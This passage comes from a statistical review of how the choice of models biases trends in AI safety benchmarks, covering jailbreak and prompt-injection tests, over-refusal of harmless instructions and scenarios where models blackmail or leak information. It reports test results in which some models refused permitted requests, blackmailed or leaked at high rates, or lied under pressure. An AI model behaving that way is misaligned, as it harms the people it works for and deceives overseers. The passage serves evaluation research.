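In the same study, pooling models from different families hid a relationship. Across all 72 models, the correlation between violations and over-refusal (the share of harmless instructions a model refused) was only −0.10. It was −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models. Within those families, the models that best resisted harmful instructions also tended to refuse more harmless ones. However, the researchers looked within these two families because they had already noticed patterns there, and they did not report the correlation for other families,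 so the trade-off may be weaker or absent elsewhere.

### Seven models and an apparent trade-off

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang and colleagues asked whether one safety benchmark could replace another when choosing a model for an agent. In R-Judge, models label 571 records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. In AgentHarm, they are given 44 harmful tasks to carry out. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to planted instructions. The 22 models came from nine developers, but six of the models were from OpenAI and only one each from Anthropic, Google and Cohere.

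R-Judge specificity and safety on AgentHarm appeared to trade off across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but across 18 models the correlation was close to zero (+0.02). Results from random sets of seven models showed that chance alone could explain the apparent trade-off.

The correlation of +0.02 depends heavily on which developers are in the set. When recalculated from the published scores, it rises to +0.39 without Meta's three models and falls to −0.22 without OpenAI's six. Llama 3.1 8B has a lot of influence because it had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 (0.89) and the worst specificity (0.04), having labelled nearly every harmless record unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so this small model's high score may partly reflect inability to complete the tasks. Neither +0.39 nor −0.22 is far from zero for a set of 12 to 15 models, so these results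 don't reveal a hidden trend, and 18 models are too few to settle whether one exists.

Adding models doesn't fix a misleading scoring rule. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Answering "unsafe" every time earns 0.690, which is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Across 20 models, MMLU scores correlated at +0.76 with F1 but only +0.16 with specificity, the share of safe records a model correctly labels safe.

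### Capability, blackmail and leaks

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios, using 100 decisions per model. Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. They measured capability as the average of standardized scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

More capable models looked less safe at first, but the correlation weakened as the researchers added models in two batches.

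| Model set | Number of models | Correlation of capability with avoiding blackmail and leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 | −0.45 |
| First new batch | 6 | +0.54 |
| Second new batch | 13 | +0.01 |
| All new models | 19 | +0.07 |
| Original and new | 40 | −0.16 |

The estimated change in the relationship between capability and misconduct, from the original models to the pooled set, was +0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to +0.78. That interval includes both no change and a large change, so the table doesn't show whether including newer models changed the relationship.

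The interval for the original correlation ran from −0.85 to +0.09, so there may have been no decline in safety to explain. Before testing the second batch, the researchers predicted a pooled correlation between −0.20 and +0.25, with an interval that excluded the original value. The pooled estimate fell in that range, but its interval, from −0.54 to +0.22, included the original value. The pooled set also contains the 21 models whose striking result prompted the follow-up, so it isn't an independent test.

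The direction of the trend differed between developers. The table also includes results from a second test, which measured whether models refused forbidden requests under three jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

| Developer | Capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks | Capability and resisting jailbreaks | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.71 | +0.67 | 5 |
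| OpenAI | +0.59 | +0.64 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Google | −0.60 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Qwen | −0.90 | +0.80 | 5 |
| Mistral | −1.00 | −0.40 | 4 |
| **Weighted average** | **−0.14** | **+0.26** | **30** |

Mistral's perfect rank correlation is weak evidence of a trend because it comes from only four models. Four unrelated pairs of scores have a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, one time in twelve. With three developers at four models each, the chance of at least one such result is about 23%. Anthropic's models scored close to the maximum, so small differences determined their order. The weighted averages are more useful, but both have a standard error of about 0.2.

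Differences between developers are clearer than trends within each developer's models. Among seven developers with at least three models each, the developer accounted for about 34% of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks that remained after adjusting for capability, and 57% for jailbreaks. Leaving out one developer at a time gave a range of 27% to 39% for the first figure and 41% to 69% for the second. Among three models with similar capability scores, o3-mini scored 0.99 on avoiding blackmail and leaks, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19.

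### Which models were eligible

The valid-output threshold on R-Judge removed Qwen3-32B, because 21% of its answers were unreadable, and later removed GPT-5 from another batch, because only 20% of its verdicts were usable. Wang and colleagues applied this threshold and the tool-use requirement regardless of how safe a model looked, which prevents deliberate selection on the outcome. The rules can still change the mix of abilities in the sample. On InjecAgent, the share of valid outputs correlated with capability at +0.55.

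The correlation between R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail and leaks depends on which models are included. After adjustment for capability, it was +0.41 in the 18 models that completed all three main benchmarks and +0.37 in the 20 that had the scores needed for this comparison. Adding five new eligible models lowered it to +0.23.

Missing scores add uncertainty to the study's strongest result, a capability-adjusted correlation of +0.72 between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so their results should agree to some extent. Two models, Command-R and Qwen2.5 7B, had jailbreak scores but no valid AgentHarm score. When Wang and colleagues tried every combination of possible scores for these two models, in steps of 0.01, the correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78.

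The estimate is positive whatever the two missing models would have scored, but whether it is reliably above zero depends on their scores. An interval that allowed for shared developers ran from +0.17 to +0.97 in the 19 complete cases, and from −0.22 to +0.90 when both missing models were given a safety score of 0.90.

### A steady trend that vanished among stronger models

A trend can pass every check within one set of models and still fail to hold in a larger one. *AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models propose scientific hypotheses. Each model worked once from a fixed list of papers and once by searching the literature itself. Three language models, two of which were also among those tested, graded the results from 1 to 10. Among 28 mostly open models, those with higher scores on the fixed list gained more from searching (correlation +0.695).

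Nine of the 28 models were from Qwen, so Mo and colleagues checked whether the correlation depended on one family. Leaving out each family in turn gave correlations between 0.67 and 0.76, and an interval that allowed for shared families ran from 0.56 to 0.85. But when they added 30 closed models, the correlation fell to +0.311, and with five more frontier models it fell to +0.182. Removing families tested whether the trend depended on any one family already in the set, but could not show whether it would hold among stronger models.

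Mo and colleagues consider the drop consistent with a ceiling effect, in which the best models have little room to improve, but they can't distinguish this from a real breakdown of the trend. Range restriction can't explain the drop, because the fixed-list scores of all 63 models are almost twice as spread out as those of the original 28. If the relationship were linear with even scatter, applying the range restriction formula in reverse would predict a correlation of about 0.87.

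The published scores support a ceiling but also point to a difference between open and closed models.

| Models | Score on the fixed list | Number | Average gain from searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set, mostly open | 3.80–5.32 | 28 | +0.34 |
| Closed, weaker | 4.09–5.20 | 11 | −0.14 |
| Closed, middle | 5.36–6.18 | 18 | +0.41 |
| Closed, strongest | 6.55–6.90 | 6 | −0.04 |

Among the closed models, the gain rises and then disappears at the top, as expected if scores hit a ceiling. But a ceiling can't explain why the weaker closed models did worse with searching than the original models, which had similar fixed-list scores. Many of these closed models are older, such as GPT-4o and o1, so they may have had less training in using search tools.

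### Telling chance, developer mix and range apart

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) examined how the choice of models affects agreement among more than 50 benchmarks. The rank correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models compared. Results were especially unstable for small sets of models.

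Perlitz and colleagues compared random sets of models with sets of neighbours in the ranking to separate the effect of the number of models from that of their range of ability. For the same number of models, benchmarks agreed less on neighbours than on random sets, particularly when the sets were small. The researchers recommend using at least ten randomly chosen models and reporting agreement over several ranges of ability. Their software, BenchBench, automates the comparison. Ten is still a low minimum, since the correlation between two unrelated benchmarks would have a standard error of 0.33 with that many models. Random samples from a leaderboard dominated by one developer will also usually be dominated by that developer.

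When a correlation found in a small set of models changes in a larger set, a researcher can test whether chance explains the difference by drawing many random subsets of the original size from the larger set. If correlations like the original are common among these subsets, as they were for the seven-model trade-off, chance is enough to explain the original result.

A researcher can test whether the mix of developers explains a trend by drawing new sets with the same number of models from each developer as the original. Wang and colleagues did this for blackmail and leaks. Their matched sets of 21 models had a median correlation of −0.17, close to the pooled −0.16 and much weaker than the original −0.45, so the mix of developers alone does not explain the original result. However, they matched models only by developer name, and a developer's 2026 models may differ greatly from its 2024 models.

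A researcher can test for range restriction by comparing the observed drop in the correlation with the drop the formula predicts. If the correlation changes sign, or falls as the range widens, the likely cause is chance, a curved relationship or a different mix of models.

These problems often occur together, especially in comparisons within one developer. Suppose the true correlation across all models is 0.6, and one developer's four models cover half the full spread of capability. Even if the same linear trend holds for that developer, the expected correlation is only about 0.35, with a standard error near 0.6, so a flat or negative result would not show that the pooled trend was false. Detecting a correlation of 0.35 at two standard errors takes about 34 models, more than most developers have released. Researchers therefore have to combine within-developer comparisons from many developers,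 as Nakao and Takemoto did with separate baselines for each family.

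## Testing and correcting a trend for selection

Methods for dealing with selection differ in how much researchers must know about the models they never scored. To correct a correlation, researchers need to know how widely capability varies among all models. Heckman's method requires data on the missing models and an explanation of why they are missing. Calculating bounds requires only the number of missing models.

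### Reversing range restriction

The formula for range restriction also works backwards. Solved for the correlation over the full range, it becomes

r = r′·U / √(1 − r′² + r′²U²)

where r′ is the correlation in the restricted set and U is the full spread of capability divided by the restricted spread. For seven models with 30% of the full spread, U is 3.33, and a correlation of 0.385 becomes 0.812.

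A corrected correlation from only seven models is close to useless, even if every assumption holds, because the correction enlarges chance errors along with the trend. The standard error is about 0.4. If the observed correlation were one standard error lower, the corrected value would be −0.05, and if it were one standard error higher, the corrected value would be 0.97.

The correction formula for range restriction assumes a linear relationship, even scatter around the line and a known full spread. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) notes that corrected correlations are usually less biased than uncorrected ones even when the assumptions fail to some degree. A trend that changes direction violates the linearity assumption much more severely. Among the three largest Pythia models, size and unfaithful reasoning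 on LogiQA had a correlation of +1, which the formula leaves unchanged, but the correlation across all six sizes was −0.71.

The formula also assumes that researchers picked the models by capability itself. Often they picked them by something related to it, such as popularity or price, which statisticians call indirect range restriction. A second formula covers this case:

r = [r′ + ab(W − 1)] / √{[1 + a²(W − 1)] × [1 + b²(W − 1)]}

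Here a is the correlation between the selecting variable and capability in the restricted set, and b is the correlation between the selecting variable and safety in that set. W is the variance of the selecting variable among all models divided by its variance in the restricted set.

Unlike the simpler formula, this one can change the sign of a correlation. In the earlier example of collider bias, a developer released only models whose capability and safety scores added up to more than zero, which gave the two unrelated traits a correlation of −0.47. Among the released models, the sum has a correlation of 0.52 with each trait, and W is 2.75. With these numbers, the formula gives the correct correlation of zero. But only the developer could do this calculation, because outsiders don't know how the sum varied among the rejected models.

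Real AI models usually pass several filters in a row, such as a developer's safety tests, an evaluator's budget and a rule about valid output. In *Criterion-Related Validity in Multiple-Hurdle Designs*, Mendoza, Bard and colleagues developed a statistical model for job applicants who face a series of tests. Their statistical model would suit AI releases better than either formula if developers published results for each stage.

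### A dispute over job tests

Personnel psychologists have corrected for range restriction for decades, but they now disagree about whether they have done so properly. In 2022, Paul Sackett and three colleagues argued that many of the corrections had been much too large. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) restated the case in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*.

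The argument concerns meta-analyses, which combine many studies of how well a test predicts job performance. Most studies don't report how restricted their samples were, so researchers took the average restriction from the studies that did and applied it to every study. The studies that reported it had usually tested applicants and followed up those who got the job. About 80% of the studies had tested people already in the job, whom employers had generally hired by other means.

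Hiring on a different measure narrows the range of test scores much less than hiring on the test itself. If employers hire the top half of applicants by test score, the new employees' scores have 60% of the applicants' spread. If they instead use a measure that has a correlation of 0.5 with the test, 92% remains. Sackett and colleagues consider 0.5 high for two different kinds of measure, and say the correlation must reach about 0.7 before the effect on a test's apparent accuracy becomes large.

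They therefore made no correction where they saw no sound basis for one. The table compares their estimates with those in an influential 1998 summary. Both sets of estimates also correct for noise in job performance ratings, and some of the differences between them come from newer data.

| Selection method | Correlation with job performance, 1998 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
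| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Structured interviews moved to the top of the ranking, and cognitive ability tests fell to fifth. A later analysis of 113 studies from this century put the figure for cognitive ability at 0.23.

Much of the disagreement about cognitive ability is over the spread of applicants' test scores. The 1998 figure rests on studies of a US government aptitude test that did not record this spread. John Hunter substituted the spread among workers pooled from many jobs, and concluded that workers in a single job had 67% of the applicants' spread. In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett and colleagues report that other researchers went back to the technical reports and got 77%. Applicants for one job vary less than workers in general, by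 about 10% according to an earlier study, and adjusting for this raises the figure to 86%. In a newer set of studies of the same test, the figure was about 94%. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.25 with these four figures would give 0.36, 0.32, 0.29 and 0.26 respectively.

Critics replied that a lack of information about restriction doesn't mean there was none. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) cites evidence that employees typically have about 70% of the full spread on cognitive tests, compared with over 90% on personality tests. It argues that nobody has shown restriction to be milder in studies of existing employees, and proposes estimating the applicants' spread from national figures, adjusted downwards. Sackett and colleagues answered with results from a 1984 meta-analysis. The observed correlation for cognitive tests was 0.34 in studies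 of existing employees, 0.30 among applicants when employers had not used the test to hire, and 0.26 when they had. This supports Sackett and colleagues' view that using the test to hire is what lowers the correlation, though other features of the studies could also have contributed.

Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) raised a separate problem in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*. If researchers correct only some correlations, a difference between two tests may come from the correction. Sackett and colleagues published a rebuttal the same year, *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, and the dispute continues. Both sides accept the formula and agree that researchers should correct when they have reliable figures for the spread. For safety benchmarks, Bobko's point suggests correcting all of them to the same spread or correcting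 none, because correcting only those tested on a narrow set of models would distort the ranking.

### What the full population of AI models would be

An employer correcting for selection can treat its applicants as the full population, but AI models have no equivalent pool. The full population could mean every model that anyone has trained, every released model, every model above a certain size, or every model that developers could build with current methods. Each has a different spread of capability, so each gives a different corrected correlation.

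Leaving out even one very weak chat model lowered TruthfulQA's correlation with capability from 0.81 to a predicted 0.77. The problem is more serious for a leaderboard with thousands of models, because the spread among them depends on how many tiny models and near-copies people happened to upload.

A regulator could reasonably define the population as all models on sale in a given year. A scientist studying the effect of scale has no natural population to choose, and the slope is a better quantity to estimate because it doesn't depend on the population if the trend is linear.

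Range restriction can also bias slopes. Oh and colleagues point out that slopes stay unbiased only if selection was directly on the measured score, or if that score contains no measurement error. Suppose error makes up 10% of the variance in capability scores across all models. The fitted slope is then 90% of the slope for true ability. Now suppose an evaluator picks models by size, and the standard deviation of their true abilities is only 30% of that for all models. The amount of error is unchanged, so it now makes up 55% of the variance, and the fitted slope falls to 45% of the slope for true ability. Picking models by capability score would have kept it at 90%.

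### Heckman's correction

Heckman's method deals with selection on the outcome, which the range restriction formulas can't handle unless researchers know the selecting variable. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) applies the method to women's work. Researchers can see wages only for women who have jobs, and women with low potential wages may be less likely to take a job.

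For AI models, the first step would be a selection equation, which estimates each model's chance of having a safety score from traits such as its size, developer and date:

P(scored) = Φ(z)

Here z is a weighted sum of the traits, and Φ(z) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of z. The second step fits the trend using only the scored models, with an added term λ:

safety = α + β × size + ρσλ + error, where λ = φ(z)/Φ(z)

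φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, so λ is large for models that were unlikely to have a score. ρ is the correlation between the unexplained part of selection and the unexplained part of safety, and σ is the standard deviation of the unexplained part of safety. If ρ is positive, models that have a score despite being unlikely to have one tend to be unusually safe, and the added term accounts for this.

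The earlier example of a rising bar for release shows how the correction works and why it is fragile. Average safety across all models was 0 in every generation, but the released models averaged 0.29, 0.80 and 1.53. Those averages equal λ for the share of models released in each generation, so subtracting λ returns every generation to the true average of 0.

But a researcher would have to estimate how much of λ to subtract, and these data are barely enough to do so. The three values of λ have a correlation of 0.995 with the generation number, so a steady rise in safety fits the data almost as well as no rise with strong selection. Only the slight curve in λ separates the two explanations, so the answer depends on the assumption that the scores follow a normal distribution.

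To avoid this, researchers need a variable that affects selection but does not directly affect safety. *Is the Magic Still There*, a review of the method's use in criminology, calls such variables fundamentally important and describes how often researchers have misapplied the correction. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, recommends first checking how closely λ tracks the other variables. If it tracks them closely, an ordinary regression on the selected cases is the most robust of the simple methods.

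Few factors affect whether a developer releases a model without also affecting the model's safety. A rival's launch date might prompt a developer to release a model early, but it could also cut safety training short. A shortage of computing power might stop a developer from offering a model that is expensive to run, though it could also limit safety work. A legal dispute over a product's name would affect only the release, but such disputes are too rare to use in estimating a trend.

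A more basic obstacle is that the selection equation requires the traits of unreleased models, and outsiders rarely know that those models exist. The method is more realistic for released models without safety scores, because their size, developer and release date are often public. An evaluator could create the missing variable by choosing at random which released models to test first. Estimating two equations would still take far more than the 20 or so models in a typical safety study.

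When no suitable variable exists, researchers can assume several values of ρ and report the trend for each. In the three-generation example, with σ equal to 1, safety rises by 0.62 per generation if ρ is 0, by 0.31 if ρ is 0.5 and not at all if ρ is 1. Readers can then see how strong the selection would have to be to explain the whole trend, although they still can't tell which value of ρ is correct.

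### Weighting the models that remain

Inverse-probability weighting gives each scored model a weight of one divided by its chance of being scored. Suppose a market has eight open models with an average safety score of 50 and eight closed models with an average of 70. An evaluator tests all the open models but only two closed ones, which also average 70. The unweighted average of the tested models is 54. Closed models had a one-in-four chance of being tested, so each tested one gets a weight of four, while each open model gets a weight of one. The weighted average is 60, which matches the average for all sixteen models.

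Weighting the scored models works if scored and unscored models with the same known traits are equally safe on average. Statisticians call the missing scores "missing at random" in this case, even though selection may depend heavily on the known traits. Weighting fails when a developer holds back a closed model because it did badly on a safety test, since the closed models that were scored no longer represent it. It also fails if some kind of model has no chance of being scored, because there are then no models of that kind to weight. Very large weights are another warning sign, because one unusual model can then determine the result.

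### Bounds on the missing scores

The economist Charles Manski developed a more cautious approach, which replaces assumptions about missing data with the worst and best possible values. If a share p of the scores is missing and the rest average m, on a scale from 0 to 1, the true average must lie between

(1 − p)m and (1 − p)m + p

Suppose an evaluator has scores for all ten large models, with an average of 0.70, and for six of ten small ones, with an average of 0.60. If the four missing small models all scored 0, the true average for small models would be 0.36. If they all scored 1, it would be 0.76. Large models could therefore be anywhere from 0.34 safer to 0.06 less safe, so the sign of the trend is unknown.

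Small models match the large ones only if the missing four average 0.85, well above the six with scores. If the missing models are no safer on average than the scored ones, the upper limit falls to 0.60 and the trend is positive. That assumption may seem reasonable if the four are missing because they produced unreadable output, but it depends on the scoring rule. A safety test that counts failed attempts as safe could easily give incompetent models a score of 0.85.

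The bounds are as wide as the share of scores that are missing, so they are informative when few are missing. Wang and colleagues used this approach for two missing AgentHarm scores, and their main correlation stayed positive throughout the bounds. On InjecAgent, only 38.7% of one model's outputs were valid, so the bounds on its score would be 61 points wide.

Bounds don't account for chance, so the range of plausible answers is wider than the bounds themselves. Calculating them also requires the number of missing cases, which developers seldom publish for rejected models. An evaluator can instead calculate how many rejected models would overturn the result, and place less confidence in the trend if that number is small. For example, if ten released large models average 0.70 and a complete set of small ones averages 0.60, two rejected large models with scores of 0 would bring the large average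 down to 0.58 and reverse the trend.

### Checks that any evaluator can run

The simplest check is to refit the trend leaving out each model in turn, then each developer, then each size band, because leaving out single models is not enough. The table shows the results of this check for MASK, using the published lie rates of the five Llama 3 models. The slope is the change in the lie rate, in percentage points, for each tenfold increase in parameters.

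| Models left out | Slope |
|---|---|
| None | +7.2 |
| 1B | +4.7 |
| 3B | +7.7 |
| 8B | +7.2 |
| 70B | +4.6 |
| 405B | +15.8 |
| 1B, 3B and 8B | −20.3 |

The slope stays positive when any single model is removed, although it varies by a factor of more than three. Removing all three small models makes it strongly negative, so the upward trend depends on them. The negative slope is based on only two models, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

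A trend can pass these checks and still weaken when researchers add new models, as in AGENTIDEABENCH. A harder test is to set some models aside until the analysis is finished, preferably models from a different developer or a later year.

Evaluators should also vary any performance threshold and report the trend at every setting, as Gadre and colleagues did for their task filter. In Shen's calibration results, a change of one percentage point reversed the trend between two Llama models. Choosing the threshold before seeing the safety scores prevents an evaluator from picking the one that gives the most striking result.

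If a score covers only some answers, evaluators can compare models on the questions where all of them gave a usable answer. This works well for a few models, but the number of shared questions falls quickly as more are added. If ten models each give usable answers to 90% of the questions, and their failures are unrelated, only 35% of the questions remain. The weakest models also have the most influence over which questions remain. Evaluators must select questions based on usable output or a stable belief, not on correctness, because keeping only questions that every model gets right or every model gets wrong distorts calibration.

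Evaluators can also adjust for question difficulty the way demographers adjust for age. To compare death rates in two countries with different age structures, demographers calculate what each rate would be if both countries had the same mix of ages. In the earlier example of two models under pressure to lie, the conditional honesty scores were 65.0% and 56.9%, although the models behaved identically on each kind of fact. If the evaluator gives well-known and obscure facts equal weight, both models score 55%. This method requires enough eligible answers of each kind from every model, and it can't correct for differences in difficulty within a category.

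Reporting raw and conditional scores side by side costs nothing and often explains a disagreement immediately.

Finally, evaluators can publish a list of every model they considered, with its size, developer, any partial results and, if they excluded it, the reason. The reasons matter more than the number of exclusions, because excluding models for their cost usually distorts a trend much less than excluding them for poor safety results. Other researchers can then use the list to calculate bounds or weights themselves.

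### Training models for the purpose

Researchers can avoid selecting among models by training a complete set and reporting every one. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) did this in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, training 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets: openly licensed text, filtered web pages, and a mixture of web pages and synthetic rewrites. Training compute ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. At each level of compute, they tried different combinations of model size and amount of data, and used the best combinations to fit the trends. All the models share one basic design, and their training settings follow fixed rules, so larger models weren't tuned more carefully than smaller ones.

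The "relative" in the title refers to comparing two kinds of test within the same models. If prediction error falls as a power of compute F on both, the ratio of the errors is

G(F) = γF^Δβ

where γ sets the initial gap and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. A negative Δβ means that the gap narrows with scale. For models trained on the web and synthetic mixture, error on humanities questions was 1.29 times the error on science and engineering questions at 10¹⁸ operations, and 1.03 times at 10²⁰. The ratio therefore shrank by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute.

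For the safety part of the study, Held and colleagues used 154 sets of questions about behaviours that could make advanced AI dangerous. Anthropic had generated the questions with language models. Held and colleagues measured the average probability a model gave to the risky answer. With more compute, models became more likely to choose answers that favoured self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication, but not answers that endorsed scheming or incorrigibility (resistance to correction). The table gives the change in percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

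| | Openly licensed text | Filtered web pages | Web and synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| Incorrigibility | −0.03 | −0.29 | −0.39 |

Release decisions and missing scores could not have produced these results, and the broad split between the two groups of risks appears with all three datasets. A grid can also separate causes that usually occur together. When Held and colleagues compared national varieties of English, the performance gaps changed as model size grew but hardly changed when they increased only the training data. Public models seldom allow this comparison because developers usually increase both at once.

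But the changes in the table are less than one percentage point over the hundredfold range. The models had no chat training, and giving a high probability to a statement that favours self-replication is very different from attempting it. The grid also doesn't prevent selection of questions or formats. Held and colleagues openly state that they chose a format for the knowledge test MMLU partly because it produced smooth trends. Their relative results for risk also depend on using self-improvement as the baseline, so scheming would appear to decline even if it stayed level.

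The grid's largest limitation is its range of compute, which stops at 10²⁰ operations. PaLM 540B, from 2022, used 25,000 times as much, and leading developers have gone further since. Even with perfect controls, a grid with this limit would have missed the decline in resistance to prompt injection that the Inverse Scaling Prize found above about 10²¹ operations.

Unlike a purpose-trained grid, public models include the systems that people use and come close to the frontier. But developers choose which models to release, evaluators choose which to test, and training methods vary with model size. Public models are therefore better evidence about the safety of current products, while a purpose-trained grid is better evidence about the effect of scale within its range. Neither can show what scale alone does at the frontier.

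Researchers can partly combine a controlled grid of models with public models. Held and colleagues used their own models to predict error from compute, then fitted the link between error and MMLU accuracy. The same link applied to public models from three other developers. Linking error to a safety property would be less reliable, because chat training can change a model's behaviour without much changing its ability to predict text. It would also help to compare the grid with public models at sizes that both cover. If the trends differ at those sizes, the grid's narrow size range can't be the reason, which leaves selection or training.

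A stronger design would apply each of several kinds of safety training to models of every size, so that size and training no longer vary together. Extending this design to larger models takes far more compute, since a single run at 10²³ operations uses as much as 1,000 runs at the top of Held and colleagues' grid. Only large developers have that much compute, but some already train series of smaller models to forecast larger ones, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's coding results. They could run safety tests on every model in such a series and publish all the scores with little extra pretraining.
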